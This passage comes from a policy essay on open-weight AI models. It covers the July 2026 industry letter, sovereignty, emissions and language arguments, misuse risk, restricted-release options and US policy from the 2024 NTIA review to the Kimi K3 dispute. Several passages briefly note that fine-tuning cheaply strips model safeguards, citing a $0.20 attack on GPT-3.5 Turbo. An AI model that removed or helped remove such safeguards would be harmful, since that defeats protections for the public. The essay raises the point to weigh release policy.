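Many of these supporters signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft organized and published on July 24, 2026, amid reports that the US government might ban Chinese open-weight models. Tom's Hardware counted 25 signers at launch, including chip makers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security companies, and venture capital funds. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and by August 2 the letter had 235 signers (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

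The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Some nonprofits also signed, such as the Linux Foundation, the research group EleutherAI, and Mozilla, whose foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. No governments, universities, human-rights groups or organizations devoted to neglected languages signed. Half of the groups in the table therefore had no direct part in the letter. It was an industry appeal, so Microsoft may never have invited them.

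The signers ask American policymakers to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets, tools and tests
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- help companies that build applications on top of models
- protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial measures

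Several of these requests would bring the signers business. If the government paid for start-ups' computing, for example, much of the money would go to chip makers and cloud companies. The signers don't commit to publishing any model or its training data in return, so Meta was able to sign a few months after withholding the weights of Muse Spark.

They concede part of the misuse objection, writing that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they reject a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders noticing. They want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". All their examples of attack and defense come from cybersecurity. They don't mention biological weapons,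 where waiting for a demonstrated harm would be a much worse policy.

Anthropic was the most prominent AI developer that didn't sign. In a reply three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

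OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, but The Next Web lists it with Anthropic as one of the two companies that pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that when journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on July 23 about a ban, he said that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose one. The letter does not mention China, so a company can agree with all of it and still want restrictions on Chinese competitors.

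### Which arguments the letter keeps

Of the climate, sovereignty and language arguments, only sovereignty appears in the letter, and it has a different meaning there. Foreign governments use the word to mean independence from American suppliers. The signers write that open-source software helped American engineers and entrepreneurs build their "institutional sovereignty", and that organizations using open weights will create knowledge and capabilities that "drive American sovereignty and prosperity". In the letter's sense, American organizations gain independence from suppliers that may well be American too.

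Jensen Huang gave "sovereignty" its international meaning when he shared the letter on the social network X the same day. The State of AI reports that he wrote that AI will "be built by every country" and that open models "enable sovereignty". Nvidia can therefore offer sovereignty to both American and foreign officials, although part of what the foreign officials want is protection from the Americans. Much as Hajer describes, the word holds the coalition together because each side can understand it differently.

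The signers come close to the emissions argument. They write that start-ups, universities and public institutions can use advanced models "without training one from scratch", which is the same avoided training that Meta cited for Llama 2. But the signers describe this as a saving in money. They hope that cheaper models will keep AI "economically sustainable" as people use it for billions of everyday tasks. That growth would count against any carbon saving. Chip makers would also find it awkward to praise avoided training, since it reduces their sales. The letter leaves out the emissions argument even though Meta, which had used it, signed.

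The signers don't mention neglected languages. They do mention farms, classrooms and small businesses, but those are American, and the officials they wanted to persuade have little reason to care about Acholi. Some signers might also have found the subject uncomfortable, because they are partly responsible for the neglect.

A coalition therefore seems to keep arguments that its audience cares about and that no important member finds awkward. Vague arguments are easier to keep. Sovereignty can apply to a ministry or a software company, while a claim about tonnes of carbon or speakers of a particular language is much harder to adapt. This evidence comes from only one three-page letter, though, and it was addressed to Washington. The 2024 policy brief for the G20 had a different audience and did include under-resourced languages.

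### How newspapers present openness

*One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Paris, Guo and Moon, uses a larger sample. It covers 223 articles on AI openness published between January 2020 and March 2025 in four American newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *USA Today*), France's *Le Monde*, and the English-language *China Daily*. Each article had at least one sentence entirely about openness. One of the researchers read them all and grouped the passages into themes.

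Two-thirds of the articles mentioned a benefit to society, about a third (71) mentioned a risk, and a quarter (59) mentioned a benefit to the companies that release models.

| Benefit to society | Articles mentioning it, of 223 |
|---|---|
| Innovation and building on existing models | 81 |
| Industry development, including lower costs | 55 |
| Autonomy, including sovereignty | 42 |
| Democratization and inclusion | 41 |
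| Inspection and accountability | 31 |
| Collaboration | 29 |
| Security and safety | 28 |

The autonomy category covers privacy and independence from large companies as well as sovereignty, so far fewer than 42 articles may mention sovereignty. The category closest to the language argument is democratization, which includes access for marginalized groups and regions. No category in the study covers emissions, which supports the impression from the letter that the climate argument rarely appears outside the developers' own papers.

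*China Daily* was consistently positive and never mentioned a debate between open and closed AI. *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post* covered benefits and risks, but often in separate articles, so someone who read only one article might get a lopsided view. Forty-four articles mentioned misuse, a category that ranges from scams and deepfakes to biological weapons.

Journalists also reported some claims as fact more often than others. They presented 87 percent of statements that openness improves security as someone's opinion or as contested, compared with 64 percent of statements about risks and 38 percent of statements about benefits to companies.

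Many articles were vague about what was open. The phrase "open source" appeared in 146 of 156 English-language articles and "open weights" in four. Of 92 definitions, 35 referred to source code and only six to weights, although most of the models in question had public weights and secret training data. Paris and colleagues worry that readers will credit these models with benefits they don't have, such as letting outsiders examine the training data. The confusion probably helps the coalition, because people who want public data and companies that publish only weights can both say they support open AI.

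The sample includes *Le Monde*, which can't represent all French media, and *China Daily*, which is not independent and writes for foreigners. It also ends more than a year before Kimi K3 and the July letter. More than a third of the articles appeared after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, so the results partly reflect excitement about that model.

### Where the coalition divides

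The most immediate division is over foreign models. American start-ups want to keep using Kimi and Qwen because they are cheap and capable, while some American politicians want open models to be American. In a letter, Senator Cotton's office warns that customers at home and abroad are moving to Chinese open-weight models as a "good enough" alternative. It wants foreign customers to build on American models instead, which would let the United States set "standards, norms, and dependencies".

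A government that wants AI sovereignty is trying to avoid those dependencies. Both sides can still favor releasing American weights, one to gain influence and the other to stop depending on a supplier. They would probably disagree if a foreign government also started adapting Chinese models, or if the United States used its influence over future versions to demand something in return.

Supporters also disagree about how much developers should publish. Tan and colleagues argue that weights alone are of little use to most people because they also need computing power, fine-tuning and a usable product. They want governments to pay for these through public institutions and help keep the results accountable to the public. They also object that volunteers who improve open models and tests may be helping the companies that train closed ones. The signers of the July letter ask the government for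 shared datasets but don't offer their own. EleutherAI, one of the signers, has published its models' training data and code, but most of the large companies that signed have not done so for their main models.

Open models from companies that publish less tend to be more popular. In late May 2025, people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 6 million times a month, EleutherAI's Pythia models 900,000 times and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B 29,000 times. Tan and colleagues use these figures to show that the most popular open models depend on well-funded private companies. Artzi says the underlying problem is money. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a model takes expensive hardware and electricity that someone has to keep paying for. Chinese companies are providing some of this money, possibly with state subsidies, which makes the supply of free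 models depend on China's industrial policy.

Another conflict concerns who should control the downloaded model. A sovereignty minister and Gladstein's dissident both want to keep their data away from outsiders, and downloaded weights let both do so. But the minister may want citizens to use a national model on government servers, while the dissident may want to hide from that government. An authoritarian state can also adapt open weights for surveillance. Human-rights groups and governments are therefore allies only while the argument is about foreign companies.

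### Commercial motives

Critics say that public-spirited arguments for open weights are a cover for business interests. Artzi argues more broadly that interests on every side, including those of academics like himself, keep the debate shallow. Companies that sell chips and hosting gain from openness, and he suspects that some signers joined for publicity. Open models also threaten the enormous valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both preparing to go public.

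Yandle's theory also fits the opponents of open release. People who fear a man-made pandemic are the Baptists, and companies that sell closed models, which would gain from the same restrictions, are the bootleggers. Anthropic fits the bootlegger role imperfectly, because Amodei rejects a ban that would have removed some of its cheapest competitors and says the ban would do nothing about his main security concerns. But the measures he does support, including chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, would also hold back Chinese rivals, so his position is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest.

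The usual reply is that a motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Meta stood to gain from claiming that Llama 2 would spare other companies the cost of pretraining, but the claim would be just as doubtful if a charity had made it. Hugging Face benefits when people believe that defenders need open models, but it still had to use one when closed models refused to help. Artzi himself thinks both sides have good arguments, including the closed labs' safety concerns and the value of having many different models.

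Motives are still useful evidence about statements that nobody can check yet. A statement against the speaker's own interest deserves some extra weight, as when Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A promise deserves less weight if the promiser's interest could change. Nvidia's assurance that Hugging Face will stay open to every chip maker is easy to believe while an open platform helps Nvidia sell chips, but it would be harder to believe if a rival's chips began to sell better there.

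Supporters' interests also help predict how long their support will last. When Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, people in the industry feared until he returned that the company's support for open weights would dwindle, according to the Journal of Democracy. The language communities and activists who rely on downloaded models had no say in that, and most of them couldn't afford to train a replacement.

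## Whether these benefits answer the misuse objection

Whatever their motives, supporters of open weights need an answer to the concern about catastrophic misuse. They give four replies and often mix them:

- The benefits of release are large enough to justify the risk.
- Release adds little risk because people can already get similar models.
- Defenders gain as much from open weights as attackers do.
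- Governments should deal with the risk through other policies.

The climate, sovereignty and language arguments are about benefits, so they directly support only the claim that the benefits justify the risk. They affect the other replies to the misuse objection less directly, and sometimes weaken them.

| Reply | Emissions | Sovereignty | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits justify the risk | Supports it, but the savings are small | Supports it | Supports it |
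| Similar models are available | Conflicts with it, since little training is left to avoid | Fits if the model adds a new supplier | Fits if the model handles a language better |
| Defenders gain as much as attackers | No bearing | Supports it for cyber defense | Little bearing |
| Other policies should handle the risk | No bearing | Conflicts with some controls on chips | Little bearing |

### Replies about the risk itself

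In 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines defended publishing the weights of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models on the grounds that similar capabilities were already available. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Even those versions did no better on chemical, biological and cyber tasks than open models that people could already download, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

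That assessment is careful, but it depends on what other developers have already published. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the similar reasoning behind OpenAI's gpt-oss release a moving target. Within weeks of that release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

The reply that similar models are already available fits badly with the climate argument, because a release that adds little to those models also saves little training. The language and sovereignty arguments can avoid this problem. A new model may be no better at virology than existing ones but split Amharic into far fewer tokens, or come from a country whose government is unlikely to cut off anyone's access. Releasing it then brings a real benefit with almost no added risk, which is probably the strongest case for release that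 either argument can make.

Whether defenders gain as much as attackers depends on the type of attack. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a model to find and repair a flaw before attackers reach it. The sovereignty argument helps here, because a national agency with its own copy can keep defending its networks whatever a supplier decides. Defense is harder in biology. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, Amodei worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense takes years even in the best case. He gave Operation Warp Speed, the US program that accelerated Covid vaccines, as an example of the best case. Giving everyone the same model doesn't remove that difference in speed.

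Supporters who would leave the misuse risk to other policies can cite several useful ones. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity for infrastructure such as energy grids. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. These measures would help whether or not developers publish weights, but they answer the objection only if they are working by the time a dangerous model comes out. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that this should not exempt them from risk requirements.

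*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes moving much of the control to the chips that run AI models. An international body similar to the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog, would oversee special hardware that could verify what a chip is running and limit large unverified workloads. Gomes accepts that older chips, the scale of the task and civil liberties concerns pose problems. The proposal is also in tension with Gomes's support for AI sovereignty, because a foreign company or government that controlled the verification could use the chips to restrict a model that a ministry had downloaded. A verification body that countries govern jointly would reduce this problem, but no such body exists yet.

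### How capable a model each argument calls for

The emissions argument favors releasing the largest models first, because duplicating their training would emit the most carbon. Training Llama 3.1 405B emitted about 128 times as much as pretraining the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo. But the largest models are usually also among the most capable in biology and hacking. Few organizations could train a duplicate of one, so the extra carbon savings are uncertain, while the extra capability is available from the day of release.

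Small and medium-sized models such as Sunflower and MamayLM can meet many language needs, although bigger models do better on questions that need broad knowledge. But translating a health leaflet into Lugbara doesn't require the ability to design a pathogen or write an exploit.

Developers may be able to separate harmful abilities from useful ones. Thinking Machines points to early research in which developers filtered documents about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining text. The resulting models did worse on tests of harmful abilities and about as well on unrelated ones. Nobody yet knows whether a more capable model could infer the missing knowledge. If filtering works on those models too, language communities would lose almost nothing from it. Filtering looks less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding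 one to repair.

The sovereignty argument covers the widest range of needs. A ministry that drafts letters or translates documents can use a model well behind the frontier, as Ticino does with Apertus. Banks and armed forces may want a stronger model that they can run offline. An agency that defends networks may need the best model available, because attackers may have it too. The argument is therefore easy to reconcile with safety for most government work, and hardest for cyber defense.

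A published model also helps only people who can run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which also depends on computing power, technical skill and whether the model is useful for the task. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and 30 of those had GPUs available. Organizations without GPUs mostly have to use small models on ordinary servers. Withholding the largest models would hurt them less than it seems, but it would still hurt them because developers often use large models to train small ones, as AI Singapore did for SEA-LION.

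### An illustrative comparison of carbon and catastrophe

The emissions argument is the easiest of the three to express in money, so we can estimate how much risk the savings could justify. The illustrative example below uses assumptions that favor release.

If publishing a model stopped ten developers from each repeating the whole Olmo 3 project, at 4,251 tonnes of CO2 each, it would avoid about 42,500 tonnes. This estimate is generous, because only two of ten developers stopped on average in the earlier example, and it ignores emissions from derivatives and added use. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the damage from a tonne of CO2 at $190, so the avoided emissions would be worth about $8 million (42,500 × $190).

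Now suppose the release also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost is the added chance multiplied by $1 trillion. If the chance rises by 8 in a million, that is $8 million, which cancels the whole carbon benefit.

The $190 figure, from the EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), is the future damage from a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. For a tonne emitted in 2026, the EPA's figure is $215. These figures depend heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a harm counts the later it occurs. At a near-term rate of 2.5 percent a year, the 2026 figure falls to $133, and at 1.5 percent it rises to $365. The EPA thought its estimates were probably too low because they left out many kinds of damage, including most of the harm from extreme weather.

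The $190 figure no longer has any official standing in the United States. In May 2025 the White House's acting regulatory chief told agencies that the government no longer had a uniform estimate of the social cost of carbon. He told agencies that still measured emissions not to put a money value on them, because he considered the uncertainties too great (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). The next month the EPA proposed repealing limits on power plants and did not price the climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*).

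In February 2026 President Trump revoked the government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the basis of federal climate rules, according to *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026). In October the administration decided to rescind the 2024 limits on methane from oil and gas production, a decision described in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher, 2026). The EPA had published its $190 estimate in its analysis for those limits.

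These decisions changed what agencies may count, and Clark offered no better estimate. Economists outside government still treat climate damage as a cost. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* described the climate benefits lost through the repeal of car and power plant rules as substantial. The EPA's figure is therefore still reasonable to use here. Anyone who accepts the administration's position has no money value for the avoided emissions, and so nothing to weigh against the risk.

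The last three columns of the table below show the added chance of catastrophe that would cancel the savings from 42,500 tonnes, at different carbon prices and catastrophe costs.

| Damage per tonne | Value of the savings | Catastrophe costing $100 billion | Costing $1 trillion | Costing $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $133 | $5.7 million | 57 in a million | 5.7 in a million | 0.6 in a million |
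| $190 | $8.1 million | 81 in a million | 8.1 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| $215 | $9.1 million | 91 in a million | 9.1 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| $365 | $15.5 million | 155 in a million | 15.5 in a million | 1.6 in a million |

The cost of the catastrophe matters more than the price of carbon. The EPA values reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per American life saved. At that rate, $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths, before counting economic damage. A pandemic that killed a million Americans would belong in the last column.

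Nobody can measure a probability of 8 in a million. Even the largest laboratory trial of AI and novices was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success, so the comparison can't show that any particular release does more harm than good. It does show that the carbon savings could settle whether to release the weights only for someone already confident that the added risk is below a few in a million, and that person would have little reason to worry about misuse anyway.

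Saved training costs are at least as important. At $3 per GPU-hour, pretraining South Korea's A.X K1 cost between $5 million and $8 million, so sparing one developer a run of that size is worth about as much as all the carbon in the example. The language and sovereignty benefits could be worth far more, but nobody seems to have estimated them. A release that added a one in a thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would need $1 billion in benefits to justify it. India's proposed fund of $5 billion a year suggests a government might value independence on that scale, although such a fund would buy much more than one model. Even then, a pandemic would also reach countries that gained nothing from the release.

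### Comparing release with the best alternative

The example also overstates the case for release by assuming that, without it, nobody else would get to use the model. Developers can share a model in many ways without publishing it to everyone. Open release is better than a restricted alternative only if

(B_open − B_alt) > (p_open − p_alt) × C

where B is the total benefit under each option, p is the chance of catastrophe, and C is its cost. In the carbon example, some of the ten developers might have stopped training if they could have paid for a closed service. If four would have, publishing the weights gets credit only for the other six. Their avoided emissions are worth $4.8 million, and the break-even chance falls from about 8 to about 5 in a million.

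Supporters of open weights already judge danger by marginal risk, meaning the risk that release adds compared with the alternative, and they should judge the benefits the same way. This comparison also helps their case, because restricted models have risks too. Thieves can steal the weights, and users can get around the safeguards.

### Four restricted alternatives

Under tiered release, most models stay open. Özcan and colleagues would restrict only models that cross defined safety thresholds. Researchers could download the weights of restricted models after a check, or experiment with the models in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without obtaining the weights. Amodei wants mandatory tests that would similarly exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities. Since most language projects and much office work can use weaker models, tiers would keep nearly all of those benefits. The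 other three alternatives are ways to handle models in the upper tiers.

Delayed release gives defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with a small group of users on the company's own servers, widens to monitored public access, and may end with published weights if the evidence supports it. Anthropic did something like the first stage with Claude Mythos Preview by giving selected organizations early access to find and repair weaknesses. A delay of several months does little harm to language projects, but it helps much less against biological weapons, since society may need years to prepare a defense.

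During the delay, a developer can offer fine-tuning on its own servers, as Thinking Machines does with its Tinker service. The company argues that this keeps most of the benefits of openness, a claim that also helps it sell Tinker. Customers bring their own data and training methods, so a team could probably teach a model Acholi this way, though it would still depend on the provider for any change to the tokenizer. The service needs close monitoring, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The provider can revoke a customer's access, which makes the service safer than downloadable weights, but governments seeking sovereignty want to avoid that kind of control.

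Verified downloads give the weights only to approved users, which excludes activists who need to stay anonymous. Özcan and colleagues compare this system to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which share genetic and health data with researchers who meet security standards. An approved university could inspect a model, adapt it and keep its data private. It could not publish the result freely, because a derivative may retain the dangerous abilities of its base model. Sunbird could adapt a restricted model to Ugandan languages but couldn't release it publicly. Most sovereign model projects have released their weights or promised to, so they would face the same limit.

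Each new recipient is also another possible source of a leak, and a leak would be as permanent as open release. If, for illustration, 50 organizations held a copy and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40 percent. Verified downloads therefore probably work best with few recipients, while the language argument depends on reaching many.

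A developer can also license weights to governments under a contract that limits copying and use. Kazakhstan reportedly got the base model for AlemLLM in a similar way. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, point out that a state with its own copy can fine-tune it on classified data. Licensing preserves this and the other advantages of a private copy without making the weights public. It suits cyber defense especially well, because a few agencies need the strongest models and should be able to protect them. It does not address misuse by the governments themselves, and Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for military domination or repression.

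| Alternative | Emissions | Sovereignty | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Loses savings from the largest models | Keeps ordinary government uses | Keeps nearly everything |
| Delayed release | Loses developers who won't wait | Keeps everything except the newest abilities | Keeps nearly everything |
| Verified downloads | Keeps savings among approved users | Keeps private copies for approved users | Keeps adaptation, loses free sharing of the results |
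| Licenses for governments | Keeps savings from national projects | Keeps nearly everything for licensed governments | Keeps government projects only |

### Objections to the alternatives

A common objection is that restricting a model is pointless if a developer abroad will publish a similar one. Moonshot put the full weights of Kimi K3 online on July 27, 2026, and Cheung and Wang report that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats the reversal of June's restrictions on Anthropic as evidence that they were hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. But the government lifted them only after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards,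 so the rival models may not have been the main reason.

How much this objection matters depends on how far behind the other developers are. If a foreign company will publish an equally capable model in three months, holding one back gains three months. That can be long enough to fix a lot of software, but it helps little with developing vaccines. The objection therefore supports a short delay better than it supports immediate release. It also becomes self-fulfilling if every developer publishes because it expects the others to. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because the attacks would harm it too.

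Gomes adds that people who lose access may turn to suppliers and tools that nobody monitors. The evidence for this is indirect. One smuggling network moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and 69 percent of organizations in a survey of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees used prohibited AI tools. These cases show that determined people get around controls, but not that as many people would obtain a restricted model as would download a free one. Restrictions can still reduce risk if they stop less determined people.

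Another objection is that whoever decides who gets access could abuse that power. A company that approves its own users could turn away competitors or researchers who have criticized it. A Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every customer's identity, which would destroy the core of open access without doing much about risks from abroad. This criticism is strongest when the checks apply to every open model, and tiers would limit them to the most capable ones. An independent body could also decide who gets access, using published criteria and deadlines and allowing appeals. This would take some power away from the companies but give influence to the governments that fund the body.

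Poorer countries would probably face the most refusals. Reviewers are likely to look for well-known institutions, strong security and a record of safe research, all of which cost money. Developers also have less commercial reason to spend staff time on an application from Kampala than on one from London. Nobody has tested this at scale, but the June episode is suggestive, since the first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American and even close allies had to wait. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

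Developers and donors could reduce the problem by paying for regional hosts, such as a university that runs restricted models for local researchers, and by helping applicants meet the security standards. Gomes thinks subsidized, monitored cloud access would keep more users within a system that someone can audit. Cyber defense would still be difficult, because a hospital in a poor country faces many of the same attackers as one in a rich country, but its government would be among the last to get a license for the model that could best protect the hospital.

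## The United States: from the 2024 federal review to the dispute over Chinese models

American officials began a formal review of open weights in 2024, mainly because they feared that terrorists or hostile states would exploit American models. By late 2026 they were arguing mostly about American companies' use of Chinese models. The federal government adopted no rule against publishing weights in this period, although it restricted closed models and its own use of one Chinese developer's technology.

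### The 2024 federal review

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The main concern was "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and dangerous uses, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comment in February 2024, received more than 300 responses and published its report at the end of July.

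NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk. The evidence on biological weapons was thin. In January 2024 the RAND research institute had published an exercise in which teams planned attacks with or without a language model, and the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in quality. NTIA saw uses for both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

The 2024 federal review concluded that the evidence could neither justify restricting the models then available nor rule out restrictions later. It therefore advised the government to collect evidence about open models, compare it with thresholds for concern, and consider limits if a model crossed a threshold. The weakness of this plan is that monitoring can justify withholding the next model but can't undo the release of a dangerous one noticed too late.

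In the report's chapter on international effects, *Geopolitical Considerations*, NTIA warned that rival countries could adapt American models for military and intelligence work, such as recognizing targets or coordinating drone swarms, and that the American developers would not know. Free models might also weaken US limits on chip exports, since a country that downloads a good model needs fewer chips than one that trains its own.

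OpenAI told NTIA that it had cut off state-linked hackers who were using its models, which it could do only because those models were closed. NTIA pointed out that the hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available. It said the marginal risk from rivals using open models for military research was unknown.

Among the benefits, NTIA expected open weights to spread American technology and norms. If American models were available, foreign governments and companies might not spend the time and money to build their own, and developing countries might make less use of models from rival states. NTIA also thought openness would strengthen ties with countries that supported it, including South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland.

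These benefits go to the United States, and they are almost the opposite of what the sovereignty argument promises. A ministry in Warsaw or Manila wants weights so that it depends less on foreigners, but NTIA valued release partly because those countries might then build less AI of their own. The same release can satisfy both the ministry and NTIA for a few years.

That chapter does not list neglected languages or emissions among the benefits. It treats avoided training as a risk, because NTIA worried that companies in rival countries would spend the savings on better products and marketing. Meta had cited the same saving in favor of releasing Llama 2, and whether it counts for or against release depends on who saves the money.

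### California's SB 1047

While NTIA was writing its report, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic misuse. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from biological weapons or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. They would also have needed safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

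The shutdown requirement alarmed supporters of open weights, because developers cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the requirement would hold back open-source development. Legislators amended the bill so that it applied only to copies the developers controlled.

A developer's duty of care extended to derivatives of its model, unless someone else spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and so took over the responsibility. Stripping a model's safeguards costs a tiny fraction of that. Before publishing weights, a company would therefore have had to consider what a stranger with a few thousand dollars might turn the model into. People worried about misuse think a developer should have to consider this, while open-weight developers saw it as liability for other people's crimes.

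The law would have applied to none of the open-weight models available in 2024, so the dispute was about the next generation. Training Llama 3.1 405B, the largest American open-weight model at the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens), well under half the threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He did not discuss open weights in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should guard against catastrophe, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

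### The export rule and its exemption

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which placed export controls on model weights for the first time. Companies would have needed a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, with the threshold again set at 10^26 operations.

The rule exempted published weights. The department judged that the economic and social benefits of open release outweighed the risks at that point, and no open-weight model yet exceeded the threshold. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, because requiring a license achieves little when a foreign buyer can download something better. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models that needed a license.

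In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with countries the rule had placed in a second tier. The exemption for open weights disappeared along with the controls, so open weights stayed as unrestricted as before. In June 2026 the department turned to export controls again and used them against Anthropic's closed models.

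### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, gave open models their strongest federal endorsement so far. It argued that open models let start-ups innovate without depending on a closed provider, help researchers, and suit businesses and governments with data too sensitive to send to a vendor. It added that such models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value", and that America needed leading open models "founded on American values".

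Each developer still decided whether to publish its model weights. The government's role was to make it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power, and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

The plan mostly left misuse to policies other than limits on releasing weights. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the government's testing center, CAISI, would evaluate advanced models for security risks. Both measures are sensible, and screening helps whichever model an attacker uses. But the plan did not connect CAISI's tests to the release of weights, and it included no thresholds like those NTIA had proposed, which might one day trigger limits.

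### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

NTIA had feared that Chinese companies would build on American weights. By 2026, American companies were building on Chinese weights, and officials in Washington complained that Chinese companies had used American models to develop them. In April, according to MeriTalk, the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

A week later two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. A State Department spokesperson, quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers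 Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, raised a political objection, saying the models were built to spread Beijing's narratives and censor dissent.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 intensified the dispute. Axios reported on July 20 that the administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which requires a license for dealings with listed companies.

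Blacklisting a company seems to do little to keep people from using its published weights, because they don't need a contract with it. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.3, and researchers at Anthropic still downloaded and tested the model. A listing can, however, stop a cautious bank from signing a contract with a Chinese company.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, a week after the Axios report. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that Moonshot also released tools for running the model efficiently, and that computing platforms built on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips could already run it. Users outside the United States may therefore be able to run a leading model without American chips, which would weaken Washington's remaining influence over AI sovereignty projects.

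The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* described Silicon Valley as overwhelmingly opposed to a ban. Many companies signed the July letter organized by Microsoft. Even the two chairmen investigating the delivery company DoorDash's use of Chinese models acknowledged, in a letter to the company, that businesses might choose these models for their capabilities, lower costs and room for customization (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

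### From banning Chinese models to promoting American ones

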